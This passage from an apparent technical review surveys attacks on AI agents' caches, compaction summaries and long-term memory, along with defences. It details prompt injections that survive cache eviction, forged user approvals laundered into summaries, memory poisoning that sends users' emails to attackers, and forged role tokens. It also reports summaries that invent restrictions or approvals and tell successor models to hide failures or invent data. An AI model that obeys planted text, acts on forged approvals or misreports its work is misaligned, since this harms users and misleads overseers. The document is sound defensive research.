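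KVEraser also works only after someone has found the span to erase. It handles one continuous span at a time, and the researchers tested it only up to 32,000 tokens. With a version trained on spans of up to 100 tokens, accuracy on document questions fell from 80.4 per cent for 100-token spans to 77.8 per cent for 1,000-token spans. The tool tests used fixed injections, so they do not measure what an attacker who knew about the eraser could do.

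### How much information later entries carry

Research on saving memory shows more directly what survives in the cache. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary, or memento, after each one. The server then evicts the block's cache entries but keeps the memento's, which the model computed while the full block was still visible.

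To test whether those entries held more than the words of the memento, the researchers ran the same Qwen3-8B model in two ways on 30 competition mathematics problems. It solved 66.1 per cent with the original entries and 50.8 per cent when the researchers recomputed the entries from the prompt and mementos alone, without changing how each memento was written. Some of that loss may have come from the unfamiliar set-up, because the model had trained with the original entries. But the result shows that identical text can lead to different answers depending on what the model could attend to when it computed the cache.

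Kontonis and colleagues then inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block of reasoning and trained a classifier to recover the digits from the cache entries of later mementos, whose text was unrelated to the passcode. The classifier got 65 to 71 per cent of digits right from the memento written directly after the block, while the block was still visible. The next memento was written after the block had been evicted, so information about the passcode could reach it only through the first memento. From this second memento, the classifier got 26.7 per cent of digits right for Qwen3-8B and 23.0 per cent for Qwen3-32B, compared with 10 per cent by guessing. Its accuracy on a memento written before the passcode was exactly the chance rate.

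If errors on different digits were independent, an accuracy of 26.7 per cent per digit would mean recovering all five digits about once in 700 attempts. In the invoice case, a long account number is therefore unlikely to pass intact through several rounds of eviction by accident. A simpler message, such as "prefer the other account", needs far less capacity.

Training can make the channel much more reliable. In *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues (2026) assigned a model a fruit, had it write out a sequence of numbers, evicted the turn that named the fruit and asked which one it was. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, recall reached 100 per cent when the model had written enough numbers before the eviction, but was unreliable with only 16 or 32 tokens. They also assigned a television and then offered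 a list containing only fruits. The untrained model would almost never have answered "television", but the trained one learned to do so every time, given enough tokens.

Their purpose was to make training cheaper, and the savings explain why developers keep old entries. Suppose a session of N tokens has a limit of B tokens in the window, and each compaction keeps r of them. The model can write B − r new tokens before the next compaction, so a system that recomputes has to process

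N · r / (B − r)

extra tokens. For a 32,000-token session with a limit of 8,000, keeping 4,000 tokens each time adds 32,000 tokens of processing, and keeping 7,000 adds 224,000. By carrying the old entries forward, KV-streams avoids this cost entirely. On text-based games it trained models between 1.2 and 11.3 times faster than recomputation did, without a clear loss of performance. The entries that save this work also carry information from text the system has evicted.

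### Attacks designed to survive removal

In these memory studies, the surviving information was harmless. Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) asked in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* whether an attacker could use the same channel. They started from an existing attack, visual memory injection, in which an attacker alters the pixels of a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The model discusses the picture normally and answers unrelated questions until the user asks a particular trigger question, such as which stock to buy. It then gives the attacker's answer, in this example to buy shares in GameStop.

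The ordinary version of the attack needs the picture to still be visible. When the researchers masked the picture at the trigger question, the attack's success rate was 0 per cent.

They then optimised pictures for the masked condition. They ran the model on the conversation with the picture visible, masked the picture, and then asked the trigger question. They scored how likely the model was to give the attacker's answer and traced that score back through the cached states to the pixels. A change to the picture could improve the score only by altering the cached states of later tokens. The objective also kept the model's first answer about the picture normal.

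The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. In all four settings, the server kept the cache entries of whatever text remained.

| When the model loses the picture | What it can still attend to | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At the trigger question | All the text | About 80–90% for two targets, 40–60% for two others |
| After the first answer | All the text | About the same |
| After writing a summary | System text, summary, later turns | 89% |
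| After the first answer, before a later summary | System text, summary, later turns | 70% |

The compaction results are the most relevant to agents. The model wrote its own summary, the server discarded the earlier conversation, and the picture still changed a recommendation several turns later. The researchers counted an attack as failed if the attacker's keywords appeared in the summary or any earlier reply, so checking the summary for those words would not have revealed a successful attack. When the picture stayed visible until the summary was written, the attack's success rate fell from 96 per cent immediately after compaction to 78 per cent after four more turns.

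These rates are for an attacker who can make several pictures and choose the best. For each picture and target, Dobre and colleagues ran the optimisation three times and kept the version that did best in the evaluation conversations. In a separate test without compaction, they used pictures optimised over longer conversations. After 100 turns, the attack still worked for 85 per cent of images when the researchers picked the best of three versions, but for 42 per cent when they averaged over all three. Requiring a coherent summary and acceptable replies throughout lowered the two compaction results from 89 to 64 per cent and from 70 to 57 per cent.

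The researchers located the effect by swapping caches. They recorded a conversation that included the altered picture, then processed the same words with the original picture, which gave them two caches for identical text. The attack worked with the altered picture's cache and never with the clean one. They also did the reverse, taking a conversation that the model had produced with the clean picture and processing its words with the altered one. Among cases where the original attack had worked, this succeeded 57 per cent of the time for pictures optimised for masking at the trigger, and 92 per cent for those optimised for masking after the first answer. The attack therefore depended on the cache rather than the words of the conversation, and recomputing the cache without the altered picture removed it.

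Limiting how far back a model can attend did not prevent the attack. In Gemma-4-12B, 40 of the 48 layers attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. Attacks using masked pictures still succeeded in over 90 per cent of conversations with up to three unrelated turns, and in 73 per cent of those with six.

The attacker in these experiments needs white-box access, meaning the model's weights and the ability to compute gradients through them. Dobre and colleagues tested only open-weight models and did not check whether a picture made for one model works on another. They also did not test systems that discard the old cache and process the summary's text from scratch, as a harness does when it opens a new session with a written summary. The targets were recommendations in conversation, so the attack's success rate for tool calls such as payments is unknown.

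Evicted text can still influence the model, despite the 0 per cent result for the ordinary attack. In the KVEraser tests, ordinary skill files still determined 53 of 100 tool choices after the server had evicted their entries, even though nobody had optimised the files to survive. A likely reason is that each file named a tool and the model read the tool catalogue straight afterwards, so the catalogue's entries could record which tool to prefer. The picture's trigger, by contrast, had no connection to the conversation that came before it.

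### Caches reused across requests

Contaminated entries can also move from one person's session to another's. Many servers share cached work between requests to save time. *HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual form of sharing is safe from this kind of attack. If two prompts begin with exactly the same tokens, the model computes the same entries for that beginning, so an attacker can't change them without changing the victim's own text.

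Exact matches are uncommon when an application assembles its prompts from retrieved documents. Wang and Liu cite a production study in which prefix reuse covered 8 per cent of requests and 18 per cent of prompt tokens. Some newer systems therefore store the cache for a chunk of text and reuse it whenever that chunk appears, even after different text. LMCache, a commercial product, works this way.

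The attack that Zhang and colleagues describe exploits the missing context. The attacker submits a chosen prefix followed by a common text, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions. The server stores the entries for the common text, which depend on the prefix. When another user's prompt includes the same text, the server reuses these entries. The victim's prompt contains no malicious words, so a filter that checks it won't detect the attack.

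The researchers used the model's gradients to search for prefixes that would lead to a chosen wrong answer. They tested three open models of about 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Reused entries made up 30 per cent of the victim's context. The attacker's answer appeared in 75 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the questions and the method of reuse. Several of those methods recompute some of the reused tokens to restore accuracy, 10 per cent of them in these tests. Recomputing them lowered the success rate only modestly, much as local repair left most of the contamination in the KVEraser tests.

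Systems that save a model's reasoning for later questions have a similar weakness. Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*) studied a shared store that keeps a final piece of reasoning and discards what led up to it. Their attacker uses only the normal chat interface to get the model to produce a misleading argument followed by a harmless-looking response. The store keeps the response with the cache entries that were computed for it while the argument was still in context.

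When the victim asked the exact question the attacker had prepared for, the attack succeeded in 40 to 79 per cent of cases across three models and three sets of tasks. The retained response mentions the attacker's preferred answer, so its visible text accounts for some of that success. To isolate the effect of the stored entries, the researchers compared them with new entries computed from the response alone. The stored entries gave a higher success rate for every model and task set.

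For related questions that the attacker had not seen, the rate was 16 to 46 per cent. It was 20 to 24 per cent on multiple-choice science questions, but the models sometimes chose the attacker's option on these even without a poisoned cache. The programming tasks, where the rate reached 46 per cent, are therefore better evidence.

A widely used prompt injection detector flagged only 1 per cent of the retained responses. It checked the final text, not the argument that had shaped the cache, so Zhu and colleagues recommend inspecting everything that contributed to an entry before storing it. Reusing entries only after an exact prefix match eliminates this problem. Giving each customer a separate cache would stop one customer from poisoning another's, but a malicious web page could still affect that customer's later sessions.

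### Models with recurrent state

Eviction at least assumes that the passage has entries of its own. Recurrent and state-space models, such as Mamba, instead keep a state of fixed size and update it with every token. In a simplified form, each layer computes

h(t) = a(t) · h(t − 1) + u(t)

where h is the state, a(t) sets how much of the old state survives and u(t) adds the contribution of the new token. After the planted passage and the 30,000 tokens that follow, the state is a single block of numbers to which every token has contributed. There is nothing labelled as the passage that a server could evict or mask.

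Because the formula is a sum, a server can remove a passage from the first layer's state by subtraction if it saved the state before and after the passage. It takes the difference between the two, scales it by all the later values of a(t) and subtracts the result from the current state. But the second layer's input is the first layer's output, which depends on the passage. If the passage had never been there, the second layer's a(t) and u(t) would have been different for every later token, so the same subtraction does not give the state of a session without the passage.

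The passage's share may fade if the values of a(t) are well below one, but a model that is good at remembering keeps some of them close to one. To remove the passage exactly, the server can restore a copy of the state from token 2,000 and process the suffix again. This takes 30,000 updates per layer, far less work than 510 million attention pairs, but the server must have saved a copy at that point. Otherwise, it has to start from the first token. Many recent models combine recurrent layers with attention, and their servers have to restore both the state and the cache.

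### Designing a model for exact deletion

Wang and Liu take the opposite approach with an architecture called SMem, in which no stored entry depends on its neighbours. SMem divides the context into blocks of 64 tokens, and an encoder turns each block into a set of memory rows without access to any other block. A reader then generates text by attending to the current block and to the memory rows of earlier ones. Information from different blocks is therefore combined only during reading, which never changes the memory.

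Deleting a block means removing its 64 rows. The remaining memory is exactly what the encoder would have produced if the block had never been there, with later blocks keeping their original positions. This holds for any weights because it depends only on which parts of the model connect to which. The order of edits makes no difference. Wang and Liu applied the same edits in 100 random orders and got identical memories and outputs.

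In the invoice session, the planted passage would span two blocks. The server could delete both and lose the 28 other tokens in them, or it could encode those tokens again without the passage.

The researchers checked the guarantee by planting a key and a value in a text and then deleting the block that held them. Before deletion, the models retrieved the value in 3 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the distance. After deletion, the rate was at most 0.3 per cent in all 40 conditions, the same as if the value had never been there. Deleting a neighbouring block instead changed the rate by less than four percentage points.

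Deleting a block and then generating text was 8.5 times faster than recomputing a transformer's suffix in the least favourable case, which had 512 blocks, and 452 times faster in the most favourable, which had 4,096. These lengths are 32 to 256 times what the models had trained on, so the timings show how computation time grows with length, but not that the models would be useful at such lengths.

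How much quality SMem loses, if any, depends on the transformer it is compared with. Wang and Liu measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. SMem's perplexity ranged from 4.7 per cent better to 2.8 per cent worse than that of a transformer of the same size with the same position encoding. It was 7.4 to 8.5 per cent worse than that of a transformer with rotary positions, the method Qwen3 and many other current models use. Adding rotary positions to SMem closed between 29 and 59 per cent of that gap. The largest model had about 1.5 billion parameters, and the training contexts were only 1,024 tokens long.

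A developer also can't convert an existing model, because SMem has to be trained from the start. The guarantee covers a block's memory rows, not copies of its content elsewhere. Any notes the invoice agent made about the passage are in separate blocks, and someone has to find and delete those too.

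## Carrying a session forward in summaries and stored memory

An agent's notes matter most when they replace the session. As the invoice agent's history nears the limit of its context window, the harness has to compact it. The agent then has no record of the older messages except what the compaction kept.

### How compaction works

Products differ in the details, but a typical compaction has five steps.

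1. The harness, or the provider's server, counts the tokens in the prompt and starts compacting above a set threshold. OpenAI's compaction guide uses 200,000 tokens in its examples. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, cites practitioners who compact at as little as 5,000 to 20,000.
2. It decides which messages to replace. Harnesses often keep the most recent ones word for word.
3. It turns the older messages into input for a summariser, which is often the same model with a different prompt.
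4. The summariser writes the replacement, often under headings such as the goal, the user's constraints and the next steps.
5. The harness drops the older messages and puts the summary into the next prompt, sometimes under the user role.

For the invoice agent, step 3 can lose the fact that an account number came from a web page. Step 4 can leave out the employee's instruction to confirm any change of bank details, or add an approval that nobody gave. Step 5 can then present the result as the employee's own words.

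Designers have three main forms of replacement to choose from, and they can combine them.

| Form | What the model receives next | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-text summary | The summary, usually with recent messages | Every word of the summary, but not where each statement came from unless the harness recorded it |
| Encrypted state held for the provider | An unreadable item, sometimes with retained messages | The history that went in, any retained messages and the agent's later behaviour |
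| Verbatim retention | Selected original messages | The wording and role of each message, and which messages the harness dropped |

OpenAI's compaction item is an example of encrypted state. According to OpenAI, it carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens and is not meant for people to interpret. A developer can set a threshold for automatic compaction, request it at a chosen point, or send the whole history to a separate compaction service. That service may return some of the original messages along with the encrypted item, and the developer should pass all of its output unchanged to the next call.

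If a developer adds tools partway through a session, automatic compaction stores their descriptions in the encrypted item, so the model can still call them afterwards. Explicitly requested compaction does not store them, so the developer has to supply the tools again. To determine which tools the agent had, an auditor therefore needs to know which method the harness used.

With OpenAI's automatic compaction, developers can speed up later requests by dropping everything before the latest compaction item. The log should still include those messages, because they are the only readable evidence of what the item might contain. An auditor can also test the item as a whole by compacting the same history with and without a suspect passage and comparing the agent's next actions.

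Keeping text verbatim makes an audit easier but uses more tokens, and it can preserve an attacker's text as exactly as the user's. Under any of the three designs, a server that keeps KV cache entries through compaction can also carry forward information that is not in the visible text.

### How a forged approval enters a summary

Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, studied step 3 in nine open-source coding agents. Four of them pass the summariser a list of typed messages, where each message's role is a separate field that its text can't change. The other five flatten the history into a single string and use ordinary text labels to mark each message's role, such as user. They don't alter identical labels that appear inside a web page or file.

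An attacker can therefore write a line in a web page that begins with the user's label and says the user has already approved a certain command. After flattening, nothing distinguishes this line from a real message. The attack can work even if the summariser only follows its own prompt to record the user's standing instructions, because the forged approval looks like one of them.

Dabirsiaghi calls the result laundering because the summary presents the attacker's line as the user's instruction without indicating its real source. Each harness had 15 runs, five on each of three models.

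| Harness | History passed to the summariser | Forged approval laundered |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | Flattened | 15 of 15 for each (100%) |
| OpenHands | Flattened | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Cline | Flattened | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Typed | 0 of 15 for each (0%) |

The typed harnesses' summaries often kept the forged text too, but as content from a document. In another experiment, pi's prompt gave laundering rates of 69, 68 and 67 per cent with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu. These similar rates suggest that the harness is responsible rather than a particular model, though the gap between them and 100 per cent shows that the rate varies with the test.

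Gemini CLI's prompt warns the summariser not to follow injected instructions, but this helped only somewhat. When Dabirsiaghi applied that prompt to a flattened history, the rule lowered laundering from 53 to 46 per cent on the Anthropic model, from 83 to 62 on OpenAI's and from 86 to 60 on Zhipu's. A model can obey the rule and still attribute an injected instruction to the wrong person.

An agent does not always act on a laundered approval. In tests with pi's summariser, the agent ran the attacker's command in all five trials when the history had 2,400 or 26,000 tokens, but in only two of five at 112,000 and at 263,000. Laundering succeeded in all of these trials, and in all three trials of a separate test at about 908,000 tokens. A genuine approval from the user produced the same rates, five of five at 26,000 tokens and two of five at 263,000, so the agent had not become better at spotting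 forgeries in the longer sessions.

Dabirsiaghi attributes this to the approval being less prominent in the summary when the history is longer. Moving the forged line to the end of a long session raised execution to four of five trials. Repeating it four times lowered execution to none, apparently because the summariser condensed the repeats as boilerplate. In sessions of about 300,000 tokens, the action was executed in four of five trials with OpenHands and in one of five each with opencode, Cline and Aider. OpenHands shortens every event to 500 characters, so its summariser received only about 63,000 tokens. Five trials per condition can show a direction but not a reliable percentage.

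Most of these experiments were partly staged. The summarisation prompts came from the harnesses themselves, the models were commercial ones, and the commands actually ran inside an isolated container. But Dabirsiaghi wrote the conversations, called the summariser directly and gave the summary to a simple agent with one tool and no approval step. A harness that blocks network access or requires human approval before running commands could have stopped the attack.

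One experiment used the complete pi program. A scripted user asked it to fix a failing test suite, and the project's instructions pointed to a set-up guide on the attacker's server. The guide differed between the poisoned and clean runs by only one forged line. In every poisoned run, pi first declined to run the set-up script. The operator then triggered compaction by hand, and the user asked what came next.

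After compaction, pi ran the script in three of six poisoned runs and in none of five clean ones. The comparison excludes a sixth clean run because the agent had already run the script before compaction. In a poisoned run that Dabirsiaghi reproduces, the summary kept the agent's warnings about the script but added that the user had approved it.

The clean result depends on the user's neutral question. A slightly urgent message led to execution in both arms, and a bare "ok" led to no execution in three poisoned runs. The sessions were short, so the 50 per cent rate does not describe sessions that fill the context window. All the runs that measured execution used OpenAI models and a harmless script. When the script would have stolen credentials, the agent never ran it, even if the approval had been laundered.

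An agent's recorded objections can offer some protection. Dabirsiaghi added a detailed security review and refusal to the history before compaction, and the command then ran in only one of 40 poisoned trials. Forged claims that the agent had already verified the script had little effect, because the summariser could check them against the tool results. It had no comparable record for checking a forged user message.

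The harness still holds the user's real messages, so it can check the summary against them. Dabirsiaghi's code does this after the summary is written. If a statement attributed to the user resembles untrusted text more closely than it resembles anything the user wrote, the code relabels it as unattributed. At the recommended setting, the check caught 77 per cent of laundered statements and relabelled 2 per cent of legitimate ones. A stricter setting caught 82 per cent but relabelled 9 per cent of legitimate ones.

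Requiring an exact match with a user message was impractical. Good summaries paraphrase, so that version of the check demoted between 72 and 100 per cent of legitimate content. The 2 per cent figure comes from 324 statements in only four clean sessions, and nobody has tested the check against an attacker who imitates the user's wording.

### When a summary drops a real rule

A summary can also make an agent less safe by leaving something out. Chen tested this by giving an agent a rule, then a long stretch of ordinary work, then a request that the rule prohibits. In one task, the agent was told not to send email outside the company and was later asked to email an outside lawyer. Software checked whether the agent's final tool call had the prohibited effect.

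The test covered nine tasks and seven models. No model broke the rule while it was still in the context. After compaction, with no attacker involved, the models broke it in 30 per cent of runs, ranging from 0 per cent for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the models had never been given the rule, the same behaviour occurred in 47 per cent of runs, so compaction removed much of the rule's effect.

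The missing rule, rather than the length of the session, caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when given an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs when given a summary that omitted it, and restoring the rule to the same summary brought the rate back to zero. Chen also gave GLM-5.1 summaries written by DeepSeek. It broke the rules in 53 per cent of runs with those summaries, compared with 7 per cent with its own. A developer who chooses an agent model because it follows rules reliably, but uses a cheaper model for summaries, may therefore lose that reliability.

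Violations rose most, by 50 percentage points, for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit. They rose by 6 points for prohibitions that models tend to observe anyway, such as not deleting a production database. In a separate test on organisation-specific rules, violations did not increase when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. They rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user instruction, 45 points when it was in a memory entry and 33 points when it was in a tool result.

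These rates are for aggressive compaction. When Chen varied the length limit, the violation rate was 7 per cent with 300-word summaries and 28 per cent with 15-word ones. Keeping only the newest messages gave a rate of 38 per cent, while always keeping the oldest turn, which contained the rule, gave zero.

An attacker can try to cause the same loss deliberately, by adding bulk text that crowds out the rule or by planting an instruction to omit it from the summary. With fixed wording, these attacks produced violation rates that averaged 26 and 28 per cent across the seven models, no higher than the 30 per cent from passive loss. The results varied by model. With the planted instruction, GLM-5.1's rate rose from 0 to 22 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 19 per cent to 0.

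Choosing the best of several wordings made the attack much stronger. Chen tried this on three models with the five organisation-specific rules.

| Attacker's text in the history | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk document, no instruction to the summariser | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| Fixed instruction | 95% | 55% | 0% |
| Best instruction found for that model | 100% | 85% | 65% |

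The fair baseline for the optimised attack is the bulk document, which already produces many violations. Over that baseline, the instruction itself added 15 points for DeepSeek, 45 for GLM and 25 for Claude. Claude's resistance to the fixed wording was therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to other wordings.

### When a model invents a rule or an approval

Summaries can misstate permissions even when no attacker is present and no rule has gone missing. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) cites two OpenAI reports of this during training. In one, a model continuing from a summary followed restrictions that its predecessor had made up. In the other, summaries told the next model to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15 per cent of summaries from one model and 0.27 per cent from another, and lowered the rate in later training.

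Chu measured the problem on office and coding tasks where the right answer was known, because a ledger listed which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to approval. Each of two small open models wrote a summary, and a successor continued from it without seeing the original request. Two AI readers then compared suspect summaries with the ledger.

| Model | Summaries | Invented restriction | Invented or invalid approval |
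|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 2.4% | 1.3% |

The AI readers saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. A person who labelled 60 items agreed with the AI readers on 78 per cent of them.

In one gpt-oss-20b example, a colleague approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval, but the summary included only the approval. Many of the invented restrictions in summaries began with a mistake by the agent. The agent asked to publish to the wrong place, the system rejected the request, and the summary recorded that publishing needed approval.

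To test whether such sentences changed behaviour, Chu restored the session to the moment of compaction and replaced the sentences with neutral filler. Removing false approvals reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120, though Chu chose this analysis after the results were in. In a later set of 48 runs, the number fell only from 17 to 11. When the model had the full history instead of a summary, it took unauthorised actions in none of the first 120 runs and four of the later 48.

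Chu's prespecified test found no clear effect from invented restrictions. The successor sought confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 when filler replaced the restriction, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). A follow-up on new cases found a drop from 121 to 106 of 156 (p = 0.027), but the result depended heavily on a few groups of tasks. Removing the restriction may have made little difference because the successor still didn't know the right place to publish and would have asked anyway. Stating the true permission and the correct target stopped most requests for confirmation.

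Changing the system text worked better than editing summaries afterwards. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" with one saying that only actions named in the rules or the request need approval. On tasks held back for testing, the share of summaries containing invented restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent, while requests for approvals that the ledger required barely changed (2,205 and 2,199 of 3,840 sessions). The new sentence is safe only where every required approval is written down.

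### Memory that returns in later sessions

A compaction summary normally lasts as long as its session. Many agents also have long-term memory, which they write during one session and read in another. An attacker then needs to succeed only once, because the text can return after the original page or email has left the context. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) assembles 1,227 hand-checked cases in which an agent takes in harmful text, retains it and later behaves differently.

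*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways that outside text gets into memory. A page may contain an instruction to remember something, which the agent follows. The system text may include an instruction to save useful information, which can lead the agent to store a plausible falsehood even when the outside text contains no command. Compaction may copy the outside text into permanent storage. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, including any step the attacker added.

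The researchers tested six kinds of attack on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running gpt-oss-120b. They measured how often the malicious content entered memory and, when it did, how often it affected a related request in a new session.

| Agent | Content entered memory | Later affected the agent, if stored |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% |
| HERMES | 67% | 65% |

Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for HERMES. HERMES saves information more readily and inserts its memory into the system text at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Both agents used the same model, so the gap comes from the design of the memory system. In many of the tests, however, the researchers supplied the malicious text as a labelled block instead of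 having the agent fetch it.

Filters designed for prompt injection missed much of this material. The best of four, PromptArmor, caught 84 per cent of attacks with explicit commands or other obvious signs, but only 42.5 per cent of those worded as ordinary facts or past experience. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help. A statement on a supplier's page that invoices should now be paid to a new account looks the same whether it is true or false, and the agent may save it as a useful fact. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend checking what an agent may store, and from whom, when it writes to memory.

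*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) follows one such attack over a long period. An attacker sends an email to someone who uses an AI assistant to manage their mail. The assistant reads the email and stores a hidden instruction from it. The instruction has no effect until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker.

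The researchers used an automated search to improve each email, then tested the best version on new conversations. The attacker knew the assistant's system text, tools and type of memory, but not the model's weights. The table shows the attack success rate after 100 harmless sessions.

| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| List of facts the assistant chooses to save | 85% | 15% |
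| Facts extracted by a separate model (Mem0) | 80% | 85% |
| Searchable pieces of past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Past conversations kept in the context window | 100% | 60% |

Success varied with the content and order of the harmless sessions and did not decline steadily over time. Das and colleagues reshuffled those sessions 20 times. The attack on the last type of memory succeeded in every test in 14 of the resulting histories and much less often in the other six, so the averages are less certain than they look.

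They also tested four defences. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with searchable conversations, and its last column is an average over seven kinds of ordinary task.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
| Store only the user's messages | 5% | 89% |
| Store nothing after the session reads untrusted content | 5% | 71% |
| Limit each stored piece to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
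| Label untrusted memories and block sending once one is read | 0% | 71% |

The average doesn't show which tasks fail. Storing only the user's messages cut the assistant's success at recalling its own earlier advice from 95 to 25 per cent. Under the strictest defence, the assistant can't read the inbox and then send a reply unless a person steps in. Keeping entries short doesn't guarantee protection, because an attacker can write a short instruction. With the 80-character limit applied to the list of saved facts, attacks on Gemini still succeeded 85 per cent of the time.

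### Design rules for summaries and memory

A harness should pass messages to the summariser with typed roles, because none of the 60 runs that used them produced a summary that presented the forged approval as genuine. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5 per cent. Ye and colleagues also found that models can infer a speaker from style despite a correct tag, so an attacker might succeed without forging a label. As a further precaution, Dabirsiaghi recommends giving the summary its own role instead of presenting it as a user message.

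If a harness has to flatten the history, it should escape role labels in tool output, which means altering them so that they no longer match the real ones. Dabirsiaghi tested the same words with and without the forged label. Without it, laundering fell from 87 to 6 per cent with pi's prompt, and from 79 to 28 per cent with Gemini CLI's prompt minus its warning rule, so other defences are still needed.

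Code, not the model, should record the origin of each statement when it first enters a summary or memory, because later compactions are unlikely to recover it. When Dabirsiaghi compacted sessions five times, the share of pi's summaries with a laundered claim stayed at 67 per cent in every round, and none regained the source. The label also has to follow the text into any new entry based on it. Das and colleagues achieved a zero attack success rate by blocking email, but their guarantee fails if the agent copies untrusted content into an entry marked as trusted. The agent's authoriser, the component that permits or blocks tool calls, decides what the agent may do after reading such an entry.

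Standing rules belong outside the summary, in a block that the harness inserts word for word after every compaction. This method, which Chen calls pinning, added about 47 tokens and cut violations to zero for all seven models, under passive loss and both fixed attacks. In a separate test on three models, agents with pinned rules still completed 99 per cent of permitted actions. The harness should pin only rules from a source it has authenticated, because otherwise an attacker could get a false rule pinned.

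Current approvals and any withdrawals need similar treatment, but adding a correct record beside a false one is not enough to prevent unauthorised actions. In tests with a planted false approval, Chu found that appending the true permissions reduced the number of runs with the unauthorised action only from 53 to 42 out of 142, while replacing the false sentence with neutral text reduced it to one. Removing a false approval from stored memory after an attack requires finding every copy.

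Pinning also fails when an attacker can pose as the operator. Violations rose from 0 to 17 per cent when the recent messages included a forged notice that the operator had replaced the pinned policy. Stating in the pinned text that no message could override it lowered the rate only to 10 per cent. Chen concludes that genuine changes to the rules have to reach the harness through a separate channel, which text in the context window can't imitate.

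## Labelling and filtering tool output before the model reads it

The harness receives every tool result before the model does, so it can mark the text as untrusted, cut parts of it or reject it. These measures don't require retraining the model, and the simplest take a few lines of code. For the invoice agent, this is the company's last chance to keep the planted passage out of the working state.

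### Escaping reserved role tokens

Role markers are hard to forge only if the server's tokeniser encodes any that appear in untrusted text as ordinary tokens, rather than with the reserved numbers of special tokens. The log looks the same either way. Zhan, Song and colleagues confirmed in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) that vLLM, a common program for running open models, uses the reserved numbers.

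They measured how much the reserved number helps an attacker. Each test used a tool result with forged markers that closed the tool's turn, opened a system turn containing the attacker's instruction, and reopened the user's turn. The cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark that counts an attack as successful if the model calls the attacker's tool in its next step. The table shows the attack success rate on 400 cases in which that tool does direct harm.

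| Model | Markers as reserved tokens | Same markers as ordinary tokens | Role labels in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

Splitting a marker also makes the prompt longer, so the researchers ran a control that kept the reserved tokens and added the same number of tokens elsewhere. The success rate changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Qwen3-8B is the exception in the table because it can infer from the text that a new turn has supposedly begun. When the researchers suppressed its reasoning, the success rate with ordinary tokens fell to 35.8 per cent.

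The benefit also appeared on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out whole tasks with simulated email, banking and other tools. Encoding the markers as ordinary tokens lowered the success rate there by 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B.

Developers who run their own model can turn on a standard tokeniser option that splits special tokens, but it only affects tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues found that the configurations of 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, leave out the tokens that mark tool calls and tool results. Even a forged block built only from these undeclared tokens scored between 9.4 and 19.9 points higher with their reserved numbers than without them.

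A more reliable method is to encode the trusted and untrusted parts of the prompt separately. The server encodes the untrusted part with a copy of the tokeniser that omits the step for recognising special tokens. The developer should then check that the result contains no reserved token numbers and decodes to exactly the original text. Calling the tokeniser's inner routine directly is a shortcut, but it silently drops leading spaces and emoji. With a hosted model, the provider controls the encoding, so the developer has to rely on it.

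HTML escaping changes characters such as angle brackets but leaves role markers made of square brackets or plain words intact, so it can't replace labelling or filtering. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tests for this without running a model, by passing each template's markers through the escaping function and counting how many come out unchanged.

An attacker can also adapt to correct escaping. Zhan and colleagues searched 115 to 133 alternative spellings of the markers for each model and found some with attack success rates within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended rate. On three of the four models, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token that the model represents similarly. Escaping therefore removes the easiest version of the attack with almost no downside, but harder versions remain possible.

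### Delimiters, warnings and data marking

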